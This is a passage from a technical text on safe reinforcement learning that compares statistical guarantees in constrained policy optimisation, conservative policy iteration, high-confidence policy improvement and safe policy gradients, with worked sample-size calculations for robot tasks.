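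CPO's recovery step is the most susceptible to this error because it moves in the direction with the greatest predicted fall in cost. Even if no change to the policy could lower the cost, noise alone would produce a direction with a predicted fall of 6.0. A normal update takes its direction mainly from the reward estimates, so noise in the cost estimates affects it less, though the effect is larger when the cost constraint binds.

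Achiam and colleagues saw a problem of this kind in their experiments when they used λ = 1 for the cost advantages. The ant and humanoid agents greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Overestimating this gradient makes a small policy change appear sufficient to correct a large excess over the cost limit. They also tried 0.5 and 0.92, and chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well. All three values worked equally well for the point robot, which had much shorter rollouts. Noise would explain both results, since estimates with λ = 1 include the cost of the whole remaining rollout.

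The line search that shortens CPO's step can't detect these sampling errors because it checks the constraints on the same batch that produced the step. It corrects for errors from the linear and quadratic approximations, but any noise that made the policy look safe remains.

An agent can avoid the problem by holding back part of the batch, so that the bound no longer has to cover every policy in the class. If it chooses the policy from half of the ant's data and tests only that policy on the other half, the standard deviation of the test error is 0.13 instead of 0.09. If that policy fails, each further candidate tested on the same data adds another chance of a false pass. A critic trained on the current batch has also fit that batch's noise, and training it only on earlier batches avoids this.

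Even a valid bound can fail at some updates, and the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of updates, although the errors, like the excess cost, don't accumulate. By the union bound, this chance is at most the sum of the updates' individual failure probabilities, even though each policy depends on the earlier batches. To have a 95 per cent chance that all of 1,000 updates satisfy their bounds, the agent can allow each a failure probability of 0.00005. This raises the ant's Hoeffding margin from 15.9 for a single update to 28.9, an increase of 82 per cent.

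### Conservative policy iteration with finite samples

Kakade and Langford proved a finite-sample guarantee for conservative policy iteration in 2002. With a probability set in advance, the algorithm improves the return from its restart distribution at every update and stops after a limited number of updates.

The algorithm first obtains a target policy, then gathers new data to estimate that policy's policy advantage. For each sample, the agent starts from the restart distribution and follows the old policy, stopping at each step with probability 1−γ, so the state where it stops is distributed according to d^π. The agent then takes a uniformly random action, follows the old policy again, and records the reward it collects.

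Here ξ is the accuracy of the procedure that supplies targets, and R is the largest reward. The agent gathers enough samples to estimate the policy advantage to within ξ/3. If the estimate is below 2ξ/3, it stops. Otherwise the true policy advantage is at least ξ/3, and the recommended step guarantees a gain of at least ξ²/(72R) in the return scaled by 1−γ. This scaled return can't exceed R, so the agent makes at most 72R²/ξ² updates.

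This design avoids several of CPO's difficulties. The agent collects its test data after choosing the target, so it needs a bound for only one policy at a time. The test uses observed rewards, so it has no critic bias, only a small error from cutting rollouts short. The design also replaces the unknown maximum over states with R, which the designer knows.

The guarantee requires an enormous number of rollouts. With R = 1, two actions, ξ = 0.1 and a total failure probability of 5 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 362,000 rollouts per update. There may be up to 7,200 updates, for a total of up to 2.6 billion rollouts. The analysis leaves out the data needed to find the targets, so this total doesn't include it.

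Kakade and Langford's theorem has no cost limit, but their argument also bounds a rise in cost if the agent restarts from the task's own starting states. If 𝔸_C is an upper confidence bound on the target's scaled cost advantage and each step costs at most 1, mixing in the target with weight α raises the scaled cost by at most

α/(1−γ) · (𝔸_C + 2α/(1−γ)).

Suppose γ = 0.995, 𝔸_C = 0.1, and the agent has established that its cost return is below the limit by at least 2, a margin of 0.01 in scaled values. The new policy is certain to meet the limit if it takes no more than one action in 4,000 from the target. Unlike CPO's guarantee, this one does not require knowing ε_C.

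### Testing a single candidate on separate data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tried to make such guarantees practical. They found that conservative policy iteration needed more data to make a single change to the policy in a small grid world than their own experiments used in total. In their algorithm, the user sets a minimum return and a failure probability. The algorithm either outputs a policy that passes a statistical test for that minimum or reports that it found none.

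The method uses a fifth of the rollouts to choose one candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it. The test multiplies each rollout's return by the product of its action ratios. This gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, so the method needs no surrogate, policy-shift penalty or ε. It assumes that the task doesn't change between gathering the data and using the policy.

When data are scarce, the algorithm looks for candidates among mixtures of the initial policy and another policy. This reduces overfitting, whereas conservative policy iteration uses such mixtures to limit the policy-shift error. The algorithm chooses the mixing weight by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting a policy to part of the training data and checking it on the rest.

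Thomas and colleagues tried three ways to compute the lower bound on return. Only one, a variance-based inequality, gives a strict guarantee. It cuts off very large weighted returns, which can lower the estimate but not raise it. The other two are the t-test and the bootstrap, which recomputes the average on many resampled versions of the data.

On Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the inequality needed 900 rollouts to find an improvement, or 400 with cross-validation. The bootstrap could find one with as few as 50. Across all tests on this task, the algorithm wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time, below the allowed 5 per cent. It made no such errors in the grid world or in a digital marketing task based on a company's data.

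Thomas and colleagues also proposed a version that repeats the process as new data arrive. They analysed a variant that discards its test data after accepting a policy, but their experiments used one that keeps the data. By then, the data have influenced which policies the agent runs and which candidates it considers. They argue that this influence is small compared with the benefit of a larger test set, and the low error rates support this. But if the data are kept, the strict guarantee covers only the period up to the first change of policy.

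*High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k iterations at twice the failure probability of a single test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the factor from 2 to k. If each test has a 5 per cent failure probability, the corrected bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 iterations, so a long run needs a much stricter test at each iteration.

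The method is stated only for return, but it can also test a cost limit. The safest way is to apply it to W − C, where C is a rollout's cost and W is the largest possible cost. If the new policy can take actions that the old one never takes, the weighted average omits rollouts containing those actions. Weighting C directly would treat their cost as zero. A lower bound on W − C treats their cost as W, which never understates it.

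Whether this works for CPO's robots depends on the length of the task. Suppose the KL divergence is 0.01 in every state and the Gaussian policies' variances don't change. Each step multiplies the average squared weight by e^0.02. After the ant's 500 steps, the average squared weight is about 22,000, so the 200 rollouts give less information than one rollout of the new policy. In the point robot's Gather task, which has 15 steps, it is only 1.35. That task had about 3,300 rollouts per batch and a cost limit of 0.1. If a robot rarely hits more than one bomb, testing on a new batch of that size would give an approximate 95 per cent margin of 0.01. For short tasks, a direct test of the new policy's cost is therefore much more informative than Proposition 2.

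### Choosing the step and the batch size together

*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) presents an algorithm that guarantees, with high probability, that the return never falls during training. The algorithm adjusts both the step size and the number of rollouts used to estimate the gradient. It has no critic, and its guarantee covers a wide class of policies, extending earlier results for Gaussian policies.

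A general argument from optimisation shows why the two choices belong together. Let ĝ be the estimated gradient of the return, e the largest likely error in it, and L a limit on the curvature of the return. A step of αĝ raises the return by at least

α‖ĝ‖·(‖ĝ‖ − e) − ½Lα²‖ĝ‖².

This is positive only if e is smaller than ‖ĝ‖ and α is below 2(1 − e/‖ĝ‖)/L. A larger batch reduces e and so allows a longer step. As the policy approaches an optimum, the gradient shrinks, so guaranteeing any improvement takes ever more data. Like ε in the trust-region bounds, the curvature limit L has to hold beyond the states in the batch.

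Papini and colleagues treat danger as part of the reward, so their safety condition is that performance never gets worse. Applying the same condition to a separate cost would keep a safe policy safe, but it would also rule out every update that raises the cost, even when the cost would stay far below the limit b.
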